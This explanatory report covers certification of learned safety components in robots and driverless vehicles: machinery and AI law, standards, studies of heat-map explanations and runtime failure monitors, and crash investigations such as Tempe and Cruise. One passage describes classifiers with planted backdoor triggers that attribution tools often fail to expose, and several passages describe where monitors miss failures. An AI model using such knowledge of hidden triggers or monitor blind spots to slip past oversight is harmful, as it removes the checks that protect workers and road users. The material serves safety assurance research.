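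Independent review is therefore a good answer to the objection only if reviewers can produce some of the evidence themselves. For the shuttle, they could choose winter images at random from the logs, generate heat maps for all of them, and run the detector on low-sun scenes that the developers have never seen.

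## Explainability in rules for robots

Certifiers of factory robots seldom have to examine a neural network, because the parts that protect people usually don't contain one. A network may determine which box an arm picks up and how the arm reaches it, but a simpler device, which engineers have verified by conventional means, measures the arm's speed and cuts the power if the arm moves too fast.

### Speed, force and distance

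Adler and Klaes describe three steps that machine designers in Europe follow in a fixed order. Designers first remove or limit dangers, for example by fitting a weaker motor. They then add protective devices, such as a light barrier that shuts the machine down. They rely on warnings and instructions only for the risks that remain.

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was last revised in 2025. It offers two main ways to let an arm work near people without a fence. Engineers can limit the arm's force so that a collision does not injure anyone, or they can make it stop before a person reaches it. The second method needs a minimum distance:

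distance = person's speed × time the arm takes to stop + distance the arm travels meanwhile + allowance for measurement errors

Suppose an arm moves towards a worker at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily for 0.3 seconds. In those 0.4 seconds, a worker walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m and the arm covers 0.25 m, so the robot must trigger a stop while the worker is at least 0.89 m plus the allowance away.

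Engineers can measure every term in this sum, so the transparency that ISO 10218 requires is mostly documentation. This includes stopping times and a description of each safety function, which the company installing the robot needs for its own calculations. The standard does not require a robot to explain its decisions.

Warehouse robots use a laser scanner that stops the robot when anything enters a zone in front of it. Service robots, such as those that deliver meals in hospitals, often combine a scanner with low weight and low speed.

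### Where simple limits stop working

These limits make robots slower. Adler and Klaes describe an arm whose gripper always moves slowly and gently, which is safe but reduces its output. A robot that slowed down only near people would do more work, but it would have to recognise people. Steering around someone is harder still, because the robot has to predict where that person will go. In an open work yard, an evasive manoeuvre might work as specified and still be unsafe because the developers did not consider cyclists.

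Some dangers have little to do with speed or force. A robot arm moving gently can still hurt someone if it is holding a knife, and a hospital robot moving at walking pace can deliver the wrong medicine. A scanner mounted at ankle height covers only a thin horizontal slice of the room, so it can miss a person leaning into the robot's path from a ladder.

Conventional functional-safety standards give little help when a learned component must handle such dangers, because their tables of required measures were written for hand-programmed software. Adler and Klaes add that the numerical failure targets in these standards apply only to random hardware faults. A detector that regularly misses people in dark overalls has a systematic fault, so the standards set no failure rate for it to meet.

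### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers industrial arms, warehouse robots and many service robots. It excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's electrical or radio equipment laws, so it probably doesn't cover most robot vacuum cleaners.

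Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but they must involve a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess products) when a safety function has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The European Union justifies this requirement by the "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" of such systems, but it does not require manufacturers to eliminate the opacity.

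Several other requirements affect what people can learn about a robot's behaviour:

| Requirement for robots with self-evolving behaviour | What it offers by way of explanation |
|---|---|
| Where relevant, tell operators "what it is going to do and why" | A reason, given before the robot acts |
| Record data on safety-related decisions made by software and keep it for one year | Material for reconstructing a decision |
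| Stay within the defined task and movement space | None, but anyone can check it |
| Allow people to correct the machine at all times | None |

All machines must also keep a five-year log of the safety software versions uploaded to them, so an authority can find out which version was running.

The Regulation's requirement that a machine tell operators why it acts comes closest to a legal requirement for explanation, but it appears under ergonomics, alongside rules on posture and on avoiding long periods of concentration. The Regulation defines operators as people who install, run, clean, repair or move the machine, so the requirement does not cover a worker who merely walks past. The explanation must be comprehensible, but the text does not mention faithfulness. A robot that produces a reasoning trace might therefore comply by giving a reason that had no effect on its movements.

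The recording duty is also narrow, because the manufacturer keeps the data only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. This provision gives an injured worker's lawyer no right to the data. A log of camera images, detector scores and braking commands would probably satisfy the duty, because the Regulation requires data about the decision process and does not mention an account of the network's reasons.

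### Whether a trained network is self-evolving

Intertek (2025), a certification company, points out that most learned systems stop learning before they enter service. It is unclear whether the rule on notified bodies covers these systems, because "self-evolving" suggests a machine that keeps changing. The shuttle's pedestrian detector, for example, would not change between updates.

Intertek's *Self evolving behaviour in machinery* favours a broader reading, in which a network with fixed parameters may count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. The Regulation's introductory text gives this some support, because it exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, and a neural network is not programmed in that sense. A network that has stopped learning is also just as opaque and as dependent on data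 as one that is still learning. The Regulation forbids machines to change their own settings or rules where this could be dangerous, so the narrow reading would leave very few safety functions in the category.

The broader reading therefore fits the law's purpose better, but it is a certification company's interpretation, and such companies gain business from it. The European Commission's official guide may settle the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a group of experts approved the first four chapters on 5 November 2026, but the drafts on AI safety functions still lacked full approval. IBF Solutions also reports that four industry associations asked to postpone the rule on self-evolving safety functions. The July 2026 amendments did not postpone it.

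### The overlap with the AI Act

A robot with a learned safety component was originally subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery to the part of the AI Act that lists products governed mainly by their own laws, which already included cars and aircraft. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety standards, describes this change as a late and long-contested amendment.

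Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to such robots. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's rules on record-keeping, human oversight and transparency, including the duty to let users interpret a system's output. This is a stronger commitment than the one for cars, whose future rules only have to take the AI Act into account.

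Between January 2027 and August 2028, robot makers must meet the Machinery Regulation's own requirements but not yet the AI Act's duty to make output interpretable. This gap would exist even without the move to the new list, because the same amendments postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products to August 2028.

In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, expects that manufacturers will no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. It notes that the Machinery Regulation does not yet have harmonised standards on AI, which would give manufacturers a presumption of compliance. Until it does, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act.

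### Grading learned components

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024 on AI and functional safety, grades a learned component in two ways. The first is by its use:

| Usage level | Role of the learned component | Example in a warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions within a safety function | Decides whether to stop for a person |
| A2 | Works within the safety system without making those decisions | Checks whether the scanner's window is dirty |
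| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers during development only | Suggests test cases |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Slows the robot early, so the scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Sits outside and cannot affect it | Chooses which shelf to visit next |

The second grade depends on how well existing methods cover the technology. Engineers can assure a class I component with existing functional-safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods to supplement them. For class III, no adequate set of methods is known. A short decision tree that engineers can review rule by rule might belong in class I, whereas the developers of a neural person detector would have to argue that it belongs in class II.

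The report discusses transparency and explainability as one of several properties that affect risk, along with the degree of automation and the complexity of the environment. Explainability can therefore help a developer argue for a better class, but does not decide the class by itself. As a technical report, it contains no binding requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain them, and has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

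### Measuring transparency for each audience

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, deals with transparency directly. It defines levels from 0, no transparency, to 5, and applies them separately to users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. The levels for users are roughly as follows:

| Level | What the user of a warehouse robot gets |
|---|---|
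| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot behaves |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if this happened?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation, adapted to the user's needs |

For accident investigators, the levels rise from basic records of what the robot did to a dedicated data recorder and logs that include the reasons for its decisions. A robot can score well for one audience and badly for another if, for example, it has an excellent "why" button but records nothing.

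IEEE 7001 does not specify which level a robot should reach. A hospital could write "level 3 for users" into a purchase contract, and an assessor could then check whether the robot has the required function. That contract term is more precise than the Machinery Regulation's requirement for a comprehensible reason. IEEE 7001 also defines transparency as honest information about the causes of behaviour, which is close to faithfulness. But it is much easier for an assessor to confirm that the function exists than that its answers are true, so a high level is weak evidence of safety.

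### A warehouse robot that slows near workers

Suppose a mobile robot drives through a warehouse at 2 m/s and slows to 0.5 m/s when its neural network detects a worker in the camera image. It also has a certified laser scanner. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 m/s², so its stopping distances are:

at 2 m/s: 2 × 0.3 + 2² / (2 × 1.5) ≈ 1.9 m

at 0.5 m/s: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5² / (2 × 1.5) ≈ 0.2 m

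In the first design, verified speed sensors set the scanner's stopping zone. The zone reaches 2 m ahead at full speed and shrinks to 0.3 m when the robot moves slowly. If the network misses a worker, the robot keeps moving fast, so the zone stays long and the scanner stops the robot in time.

The second design avoids needless stops. The scanner cannot tell a worker from a pallet, so at full speed the robot halts whenever a pallet sticks into the aisle. The designers therefore let the network shrink the zone to 0.3 m whenever it detects nobody. If it misses a worker, the robot travels 0.6 m before its brakes engage, and hits the worker at full speed.

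| | Speed sensors set the zone | The network sets the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Usage level in TR 5469 | C | A1 |
| Is the network a safety function? | No, because the scanner provides the protection | Yes |
| Who assesses it? | The manufacturer can assess the robot | A notified body, if the network counts as self-evolving |
| Main evidence | Braking tests and the scanner's certificate | The same, plus proof that the network almost never misses a worker |

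The second design could avoid assessment by a notified body if "self-evolving" has the narrow meaning and the manufacturer builds the detector into the robot. If another company sells the detector separately, the detector falls at least into a second category, devices that detect people. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, states that manufacturers in this category may assess their own products only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. No such standards on AI exist yet, so a separately sold detector would need a notified body under either meaning of "self-evolving".

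Proving that the network almost never misses a worker would be very hard. A common target for this kind of protective function is less than one dangerous hardware failure per million hours. If engineers applied the same figure to missed workers, and the robot met a worker ten times an hour, the network could miss at most one worker in ten million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 30 million encounters without a miss. The best error rate Adler and Klaes give for common classification tasks is one in a thousand. At that rate, the robot would miss a worker about every 100 hours.

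An explanation would not change the verdict on the first design, because its safety does not depend on the network. For the second design, even a convincing heat map could not make up for the missing encounters. An unfavourable one might matter more. If it showed that the network responds mainly to high-visibility vests, which everyone in the test images wore, the notified body could ask for tests with visitors in ordinary clothes, and the robot might fail them. The manufacturer could respond by requiring everyone in the warehouse to wear a vest, but the workers' safety would then depend on an instruction, which the Machinery Regulation allows only for risks that design and protective devices cannot remove. Letting the speed sensors set the zone would make the instruction unnecessary, but the robot would sometimes stop when it didn't need to.

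## Whether explanations find faults that testing missed

The heat map that revealed a warehouse robot's reliance on high-visibility vests is an invented example, but researchers have run experiments on whether explanations expose faults, mostly on networks for cars. Such an experiment can show that explanations add to testing only if it compares what engineers found with them to what they could have found without them.

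### Sorting failures by cause

A test shows engineers which images a network got wrong, but not what those images have in common. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, presented a method called HUDD that groups failed images by their heat maps. They developed it with IEE, a company that makes sensors for car interiors, such as a camera that estimates where the driver is looking. HUDD works as follows:

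1. It collects the test images that the network got wrong.
2. It computes a heat map for each image at every internal layer of the network, by passing the output score backwards and dividing it among the units that contributed to it.
3. It measures how much each pair of heat maps differs, and merges the most similar images into groups. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest groups.
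4. An engineer looks at about five images from each group and decides what they share.

The gaze network made 5,371 errors, which HUDD sorted into 16 groups. An engineer would look at five images from each group, for a total of 80, or 1.5% of the errors.

Fahmy and colleagues checked the groups using simulated images, for which they knew settings such as head angle. They listed in advance the values likely to cause errors, such as a gaze on the boundary between two directions. Almost nine in ten groups matched a listed value for the gaze and head-pose networks, compared with 57% for a network that detects closed eyes.

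Two of the groups that matched nothing contained faces with visible white teeth, which did not appear in the training images and which nobody had listed as a risk. HUDD therefore helped to identify an unsuspected cause of failures that testing had already found. An engineer might also have noticed the teeth without HUDD. If the 17 groups of head-pose errors were equally large, a random sample of 85 failed images would have included about ten with visible teeth.

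### Choosing images for retraining

HUDD also selects new images that resemble the failures, so that engineers can label them and retrain the network. Fahmy and colleagues compared this with labelling the same number of randomly chosen images. They tried two ways of using the random images, and the table gives the better of those two results for each network.

| Task | Accuracy before | After retraining with random images | After retraining with HUDD's images |
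|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 96.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Closed eyes | 88.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| Head pose | 44.1% | 66.7% | 68.1% |
| Facial landmarks | 45.0% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| Traffic signs | 81.7% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.1% | 96.7% | 97.0% |

HUDD did better on all six networks, but most of the improvement came from having more images. For head pose, random images alone provided about 23 of the 24 percentage points gained. HUDD helped most with closed eyes, where it reduced the error rate from 7.7% to 5.6%.

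HUDD's small advantage could be even smaller on new images, because the team measured accuracy on the same test images whose errors had guided HUDD's selection. HUDD also needed a much larger pool of images. For gaze direction, it selected 1,615 images from 72,500, while the random method needed only 1,615. This matters little if a simulator can produce the images easily, but more if someone has to drive around collecting them.

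### Grouping failures without heat maps

The same research group later developed an alternative called SAFE. It uses a second network, already trained on everyday photographs, to describe what each failed image looks like, then groups the images by those descriptions. It doesn't use the internal workings of the network under test. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) notes that comparing heat maps can take a lot of computation when a layer has thousands of units.

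Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, compared 99 versions of these methods on six networks. They planted faults such as blur, darkness and a hand over the mouth, so they knew which images belonged together. They measured purity, the share of a group's images that have the same cause, and coverage, the share of causes that account for nearly all the images in at least one group.

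The versions that used image descriptions without further training had a median purity of 80%, compared with 65% for versions that used heat maps or another kind of image compression. The version the team recommends uses image descriptions and achieved 94% purity and 97% coverage.

Heat maps did worse because they show which parts of an image influenced the output, whereas blur affects every part. Two blurred faces may end up in different groups if one has a shadow over the mouth and the other over the eyes. An engineer would then see two problems with shadows and might miss the blur.

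Heat maps did better on failures that had not been planted. On three of the networks, one heat-map version produced the purest groups, at 92% compared with 87% for the recommended version. But it covered only 91% of the known causes, compared with 100% for the recommended version. Attaoui and colleagues prefer the recommended version because missing a cause is worse in a safety-critical system than having a few stray images in a group.

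Rare causes were difficult for every method. The recommended version covered all the common causes but only 85% of those that each accounted for less than 18% of failures, and no version did well on causes that accounted for less than 5%. Rare causes matter most to a certifier because developers have probably already fixed the common ones.

### A car that brakes because its brake light is on

Grouping failures does not help when a faulty network passes its tests. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes one way this can happen. Suppose a network learns to drive by copying recordings of a human driver, and the video shows a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network may learn to brake when the light is on, regardless of pedestrians.

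This network predicts the driver's braking very well on new recordings from the same car. When it drives the car itself, it never begins to brake, because it relies on a dashboard light that comes on only after someone has braked. Covering the dashboard would make it drive better, even though it would have less information. More recordings of the same kind may not help, because the light and the braking coincide in those too.

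De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in simple control tasks and video games by showing networks their own previous action. The networks predicted an expert's recorded actions almost without error, but performed worse when they acted for themselves. To correct this, the team trained a network that could work with different combinations of inputs, then found the right combination by letting it act or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations.

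A heat map that highlighted the dashboard light could reveal this fault before the car moved. An engineer who had not suspected the light would only need to realise that a driver should not be looking at it. This may be the best case for explanations, because tests on recorded data would miss the fault. However, a short drive in a simulator would also expose it, since the car would fail to brake. The study did not compare heat maps with simulated driving.

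### When nobody knows what to look for

A glowing dashboard light is easy to recognise as a suspicious cue. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested less obvious cues. Julius Adebayo, who led the earlier experiments on scrambled networks, and his colleagues added artificial signals to training images so that networks would learn to rely on them. They then tried heat maps, concept-based explanations and methods that rank training images by their influence on a prediction.

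These explanations were ineffective when the user did not already know what the signal was, especially if it was a subtle one such as a blurred background. A heat map can highlight the background but cannot show that the network is responding to the blur. Some heat maps also wrongly suggested that a network relied on a signal. Such false alarms waste engineers' time and could lead them to retrain a network that did not have the fault.

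For the shuttle, this means that an engineer who suspects the model relies on crosswalk markings can look for them in the heat maps. But if the engineer doesn't know that most of the pedestrian images came from one slightly blurry camera, the heat maps are unlikely to reveal it.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) tested 16 attribution methods on an image classifier with 12 planted triggers. Each trigger, such as a small patch in the image, made the classifier give a particular wrong answer. The methods often failed to point to the triggers, even when given images that contained them. These conditions were favourable, since an engineer would not normally have images containing an unknown trigger. If the engineer did, an ordinary test would already show that the classifier got them wrong.

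The team also tried methods that generate images to provoke a particular answer, and so do not need an existing photograph of the trigger. These helped people identify some triggers but not others. Casper and colleagues remark that interpretability tools have found comparatively few previously unknown bugs.

The NVIDIA study of altered driving clips by Priyadershi and colleagues had a similar result for a recent driving model. In cases where an alteration such as fog moved the end of the planned path by more than a metre but left the reasoning trace unchanged, SHAP listed the alteration among its five most important features 52.9% of the time. This could help an engineer decide what to investigate first, but the team had already picked up all seven alterations with a simple comparison of clips.

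### Turning heat maps into an alarm

Explanations may also be useful during operation if software can detect when they start to look unusual. In an early attempt, *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict a driving model's steering errors. The second network predicted these errors better from heat maps than from the camera images.

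A predictor of this kind has to learn from examples of errors, which may be scarce for a good driving model. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, presented an alarm that learns only from normal driving:

1. The software computes a heat map for each image of normal driving, averaging the gradients over 20 noisy copies of the image.
2. It reduces each map to a single score. This can be the map's average intensity, its change since the previous map, or the error made by a network that has learned to reproduce normal maps.
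3. It takes the highest score in each short window of driving, and sets a threshold that about 5% of normal windows will exceed.
4. On the road, it gives a warning whenever the score exceeds the threshold.

The team tested ThirdEye on a lane-keeping model in a simulator, where the car left the road 349 times. About a third of these failures happened in darkness or bad weather. The rest happened in normal sunshine, with deliberately faulty versions of the model, such as one trained on wrongly labelled data.

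They compared ThirdEye with SelfOracle, which tries to reconstruct each camera image and warns when the reconstruction is poor, because the scene is then probably unfamiliar. The table shows how many failures each system predicted and how many of its warnings were correct, averaged over predictions made one, two and three seconds ahead. For ThirdEye, the table uses the score for changes between maps.

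| Cause of failure | ThirdEye: failures predicted | ThirdEye: correct warnings | SelfOracle: failures predicted | SelfOracle: correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness and severe weather | 100% | 30% | 87% | 23% |
| Milder weather | 96% | 34% | 98% | 23% |
| Faulty driving model | 100% | 69% | 74% | 48% |
| Average | 99% | 44% | 86% | 31% |

ThirdEye, which uses information from inside the model, had its largest advantage over SelfOracle when the model itself was faulty. SelfOracle uses only the camera image, and a sunny road looks normal even when the model is about to steer badly. In milder weather, which makes the image itself unusual, SelfOracle predicted slightly more of the failures than ThirdEye did.

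ThirdEye's success does not show that its heat maps explain the driving. The method can work even if the maps do not faithfully reflect how the driving model makes decisions, as long as they change before the car leaves the road.

The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If 5% of one-second windows in normal driving set off the alarm, each vehicle would give three false alarms a minute, and a supervisor watching ten shuttles would get 30 a minute. If each shuttle had one real failure every 1,000 hours, there would be 180,000 false alarms for each real one. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but might miss more failures.

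### Alarms that do not use explanations

Two members of the ThirdEye team later helped to test a simpler idea, measuring how uncertain a driving model is. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Grewal, Tonella and Stocco tested methods for doing this. One method trains several copies of the model and gives a warning when their steering outputs diverge. Another runs a single model repeatedly, with different random units switched off each time, and measures how much its outputs vary.

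Both methods outperformed ThirdEye and SelfOracle in the same simulator, on failures caused by unfamiliar conditions and by faulty models. Disagreement between copies predicted most failures with no false alarms. This weakens the case for using heat maps to raise alarms, although the result comes from one fairly simple simulator and may not hold on real roads.

Software can also use a model's internal activations without turning them into an explanation. Gu and colleagues (2025) did this for vision-language-action models that control robot arms, with a method also named SAFE. They trained a small detector on the activations from successful and failed attempts, and it predicted failures on tasks outside its training data better than the alternatives they tried. The detector outputs a single number, which can be used to stop the robot but doesn't show an engineer what went wrong.

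Another alternative is to check a network's outputs without examining how it works. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) used a fixed rule to monitor a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Any pedestrian detected within 30 metres had to remain detected, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of images. The check used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

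The test used 100 ordinary scenes and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed in 31 of the difficult scenes, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor gave no false alarms in the ordinary scenes, so we can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate there is below 3.6%.

The detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because Yang and Wang counted a failure whenever the detector broke the same kind of rule that the monitor checks. In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector had classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule also applies only to people the detector has found at least once, so the monitor cannot catch the error when the detector misses a pedestrian from the start.

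Yang and Wang did not run a heat-map alarm on the same scenes, so their 29 out of 31 is not comparable with ThirdEye's 99%. Their monitor does have one clear advantage as an explanation, because its warnings can include which rule the detector broke and by how much, and anyone with the recording can check this.

### The same effort spent on more tests

It is still unknown whether explanations find faults that an equal effort in testing would miss. None of these experiments gave one team an explanation method and another team the same amount of time to design and run more tests. HUDD's retraining experiment comes closest, because it used the same number of labelled images for each method, but it measured accuracy, not the number of faults found. Atakishiyev and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had not yet rigorously explored the safety benefits of explanations in end-to-end driving.

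The experiments suggest that explanations work better when engineers already suspect a particular fault. The white teeth are an exception, but there the engineers had groups of failed images to compare. Explanations mostly failed in the experiments with hidden signals, where people had to use them to recognise an unknown cue.

Engineers can usually test directly for a fault they suspect, so explanations can help most when a fault is both rare and unsuspected. Suppose one in a thousand workers in the warehouse wears no high-visibility vest, and the robot always fails to detect these workers. Testers who chose encounters at random would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including one such worker. If a heat map drew engineers' attention to the vests, they could stage 50 encounters without vests in an afternoon. But a tester who had listed clothing as something to vary would have staged the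 same encounters without a heat map.

Researchers could settle the question with a fairly simple experiment. They could take ten detectors that had passed the usual tests despite hidden faults, and ten with no faults. One team would look for faults using explanations and any tests these suggested, while another would spend the same number of hours on testing alone. The detectors with no faults would show how often each team reported a fault that did not exist.

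Suppose the team with explanations found faults in six of the ten faulty detectors and wrongly reported one in one of the ten sound detectors. If sound and faulty detectors were equally common, a detector in which the team found nothing would be 2.25 times as likely to be sound as faulty (0.9/0.4). A certifier could then raise the probability that this detector is sound from 0.50 to about 0.69. If the team that only ran tests got the same results, the certifier would have no reason to ask for explanations.

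## Explaining single decisions to operators and accident investigators

Operators and accident investigators usually start from a single decision, whereas engineers searching for hidden faults can study thousands of images before a vehicle enters service.

### What a driver gains from a reason

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested spoken messages in a simulated car that could brake by itself. Just before it braked, the car announced what it was doing ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), or both. Drivers performed poorly when they heard only what the car was doing. They preferred hearing only the reason, and drove better with it. Hearing both led to the safest driving but more negative feelings.

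The message "Obstacle ahead" describes the road, not the car's software. Drivers who see it know where to look and can immediately check whether it is right. Any sensor that detected the obstacle could have triggered the same message, so the result is better evidence for giving drivers useful warnings than for explaining neural networks to them.

Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, examined what happens when the reasons are wrong. In their simulated driving study, 232 people judged an automated car that drove identically in every condition, while its explanations were accurate or contained a low or high level of error. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) gives these averages:

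| Explanations | Preference for relying on the car | Confidence in its driving |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.65 | 5.16 |
| Low error | 2.43 | 3.68 |
| High error | 1.60 | 2.84 |

The first column comes from a two-way choice, rescaled to run from 1 to 10. If 10 means relying on the car, about 29% of the answers favoured the car when the explanations were accurate, 16% when they had low error and 7% when they had high error. People also thought the car drove worse, although its driving hadn't changed.

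This reaction can be sensible if one perception network supplies both the explanation and the driving, because a car that describes a cyclist as a parked van may soon drive as if the cyclist were one. But a driving model may also produce its explanations and its path largely separately, as the KAIST experiments suggest. In that case, a wrong or convincing explanation is only weak evidence of how well the car drives.

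### Trust without better judgement

An explanation helps an operator judge a system's decisions only if it makes the correct ones easier to tell from the wrong ones. Much of the interest in explanations, however, is in limiting the loss of trust. In the University of Michigan article *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, about a 2019 simulator study, a researcher says that explaining oneself is a good way to minimise a loss of trust, and that the same applies to machines.

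Suppose, using invented figures, that the supervisor of the hospital shuttles reviews 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are dangerously wrong. Without explanations, the supervisor accepts 90% of the correct decisions and half of the wrong ones. With fluent explanations, the supervisor accepts 98% of the correct decisions and 80% of the wrong ones. The supervisor now judges 964 decisions correctly instead of 892, because there are fewer needless interventions, but accepts 16 dangerous decisions instead of 10.

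A study that measured trust, or even overall accuracy, would count this as a success. Experimenters have to include cases in which the machine is wrong, and count how often people notice, to find the problem. Kaufman and Kirsh kept the driving the same, so we can't tell from their ratings whether good explanations help people recognise bad driving.

### How little time a takeover allows

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how little time an operator may have. On 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo SUV that Uber's self-driving division was testing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator at the wheel had a television show streaming on her phone, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that she had been looking down for five of the six seconds before the crash.

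About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash itself, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. At about 45 mph, the SUV would travel 60 metres during a three-second takeover.

The SUV's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. A warning at that moment would have given the operator enough time to stop. Taking over in three seconds would have left her 2.6 seconds, and the SUV could have stopped in about 22 metres. However, until 1.5 seconds before impact, every path the system predicted for the woman kept her out of the SUV's way. A faithful explanation would therefore have been something like "object in the next lane, not in our path", which would not have alarmed the operator and would have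 given her a reason to keep looking at her phone.

Pilots and air traffic controllers often have longer to act, so they can compare a stated reason with their own instruments. But EASA also expects explanations to reach them in time to be useful.

Remote assistants, who answer questions from driverless cars, may also have more time, but they depend on what the car sends them. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash while the stop arms were still out.

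The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant was wrong. A prompt that outlined the stop arm on the image might have prevented the mistake. Such a prompt might also make assistants too ready to agree when the software outlines the wrong thing, so Waymo would have to test it with both correct and incorrect outlines.

### Tempe, second by second

The investigators of the Tempe crash had much more information than the operator. Uber gave NTSB the data that its driving system had recorded during the trip, with a playback of the last seconds, and the investigators built a timeline:

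| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the next lane and staying still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
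| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of an object of that type. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would follow that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly discarded the measurements showing that the woman was moving across the road.

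The system never classified the woman who was killed as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. This weakness is similar to that of the invented shuttle detector, which relies on painted stripes.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had introduced this delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it planned only a gradual slowdown.

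The delay looks like the decisive error, but the recorded figures suggest otherwise. Uber's design let the braking force build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Over 1.2 seconds, this would have reduced the SUV's speed by:

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or about 8 mph

The SUV was travelling at 43 mph when the system recognised the emergency, so it would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph instead of 39 mph. The wrong predictions in the preceding four seconds mattered more.

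Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had made several changes by then, including keeping the earlier positions and removing the delay, so the simulation does not show which change was enough. Volvo simulated what the SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking would have done if it had been active. Across 20 variations of the woman's movement, the SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

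The investigators could read the classifications, predicted paths and braking plans without a heat map because Uber's software calculated them separately and stored them. The timeline does not show why the classification kept changing, and a post-hoc method might have helped explain that. But Uber could make the changes much less dangerous without knowing their cause, by keeping the earlier positions when the classification changed.

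### The Cruise robotaxi

The software's intermediate results were just as important in a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause.

Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). A test of the detector alone might therefore have counted this scene as a success. The failures came afterwards:

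1. The woman fell, and the taxi failed to locate her. As Carrier Management (2024) reported, only her legs remained in view of the laser sensor, and the taxi's left wheel ran over her before it stopped.
2. The software classified the impact as a side collision when it was a frontal one.
3. The type of collision helped to determine what the taxi did next. A recall filing with NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, explains that the taxi would stay where it was after some collisions and pull over out of traffic after others. This time it pulled over.
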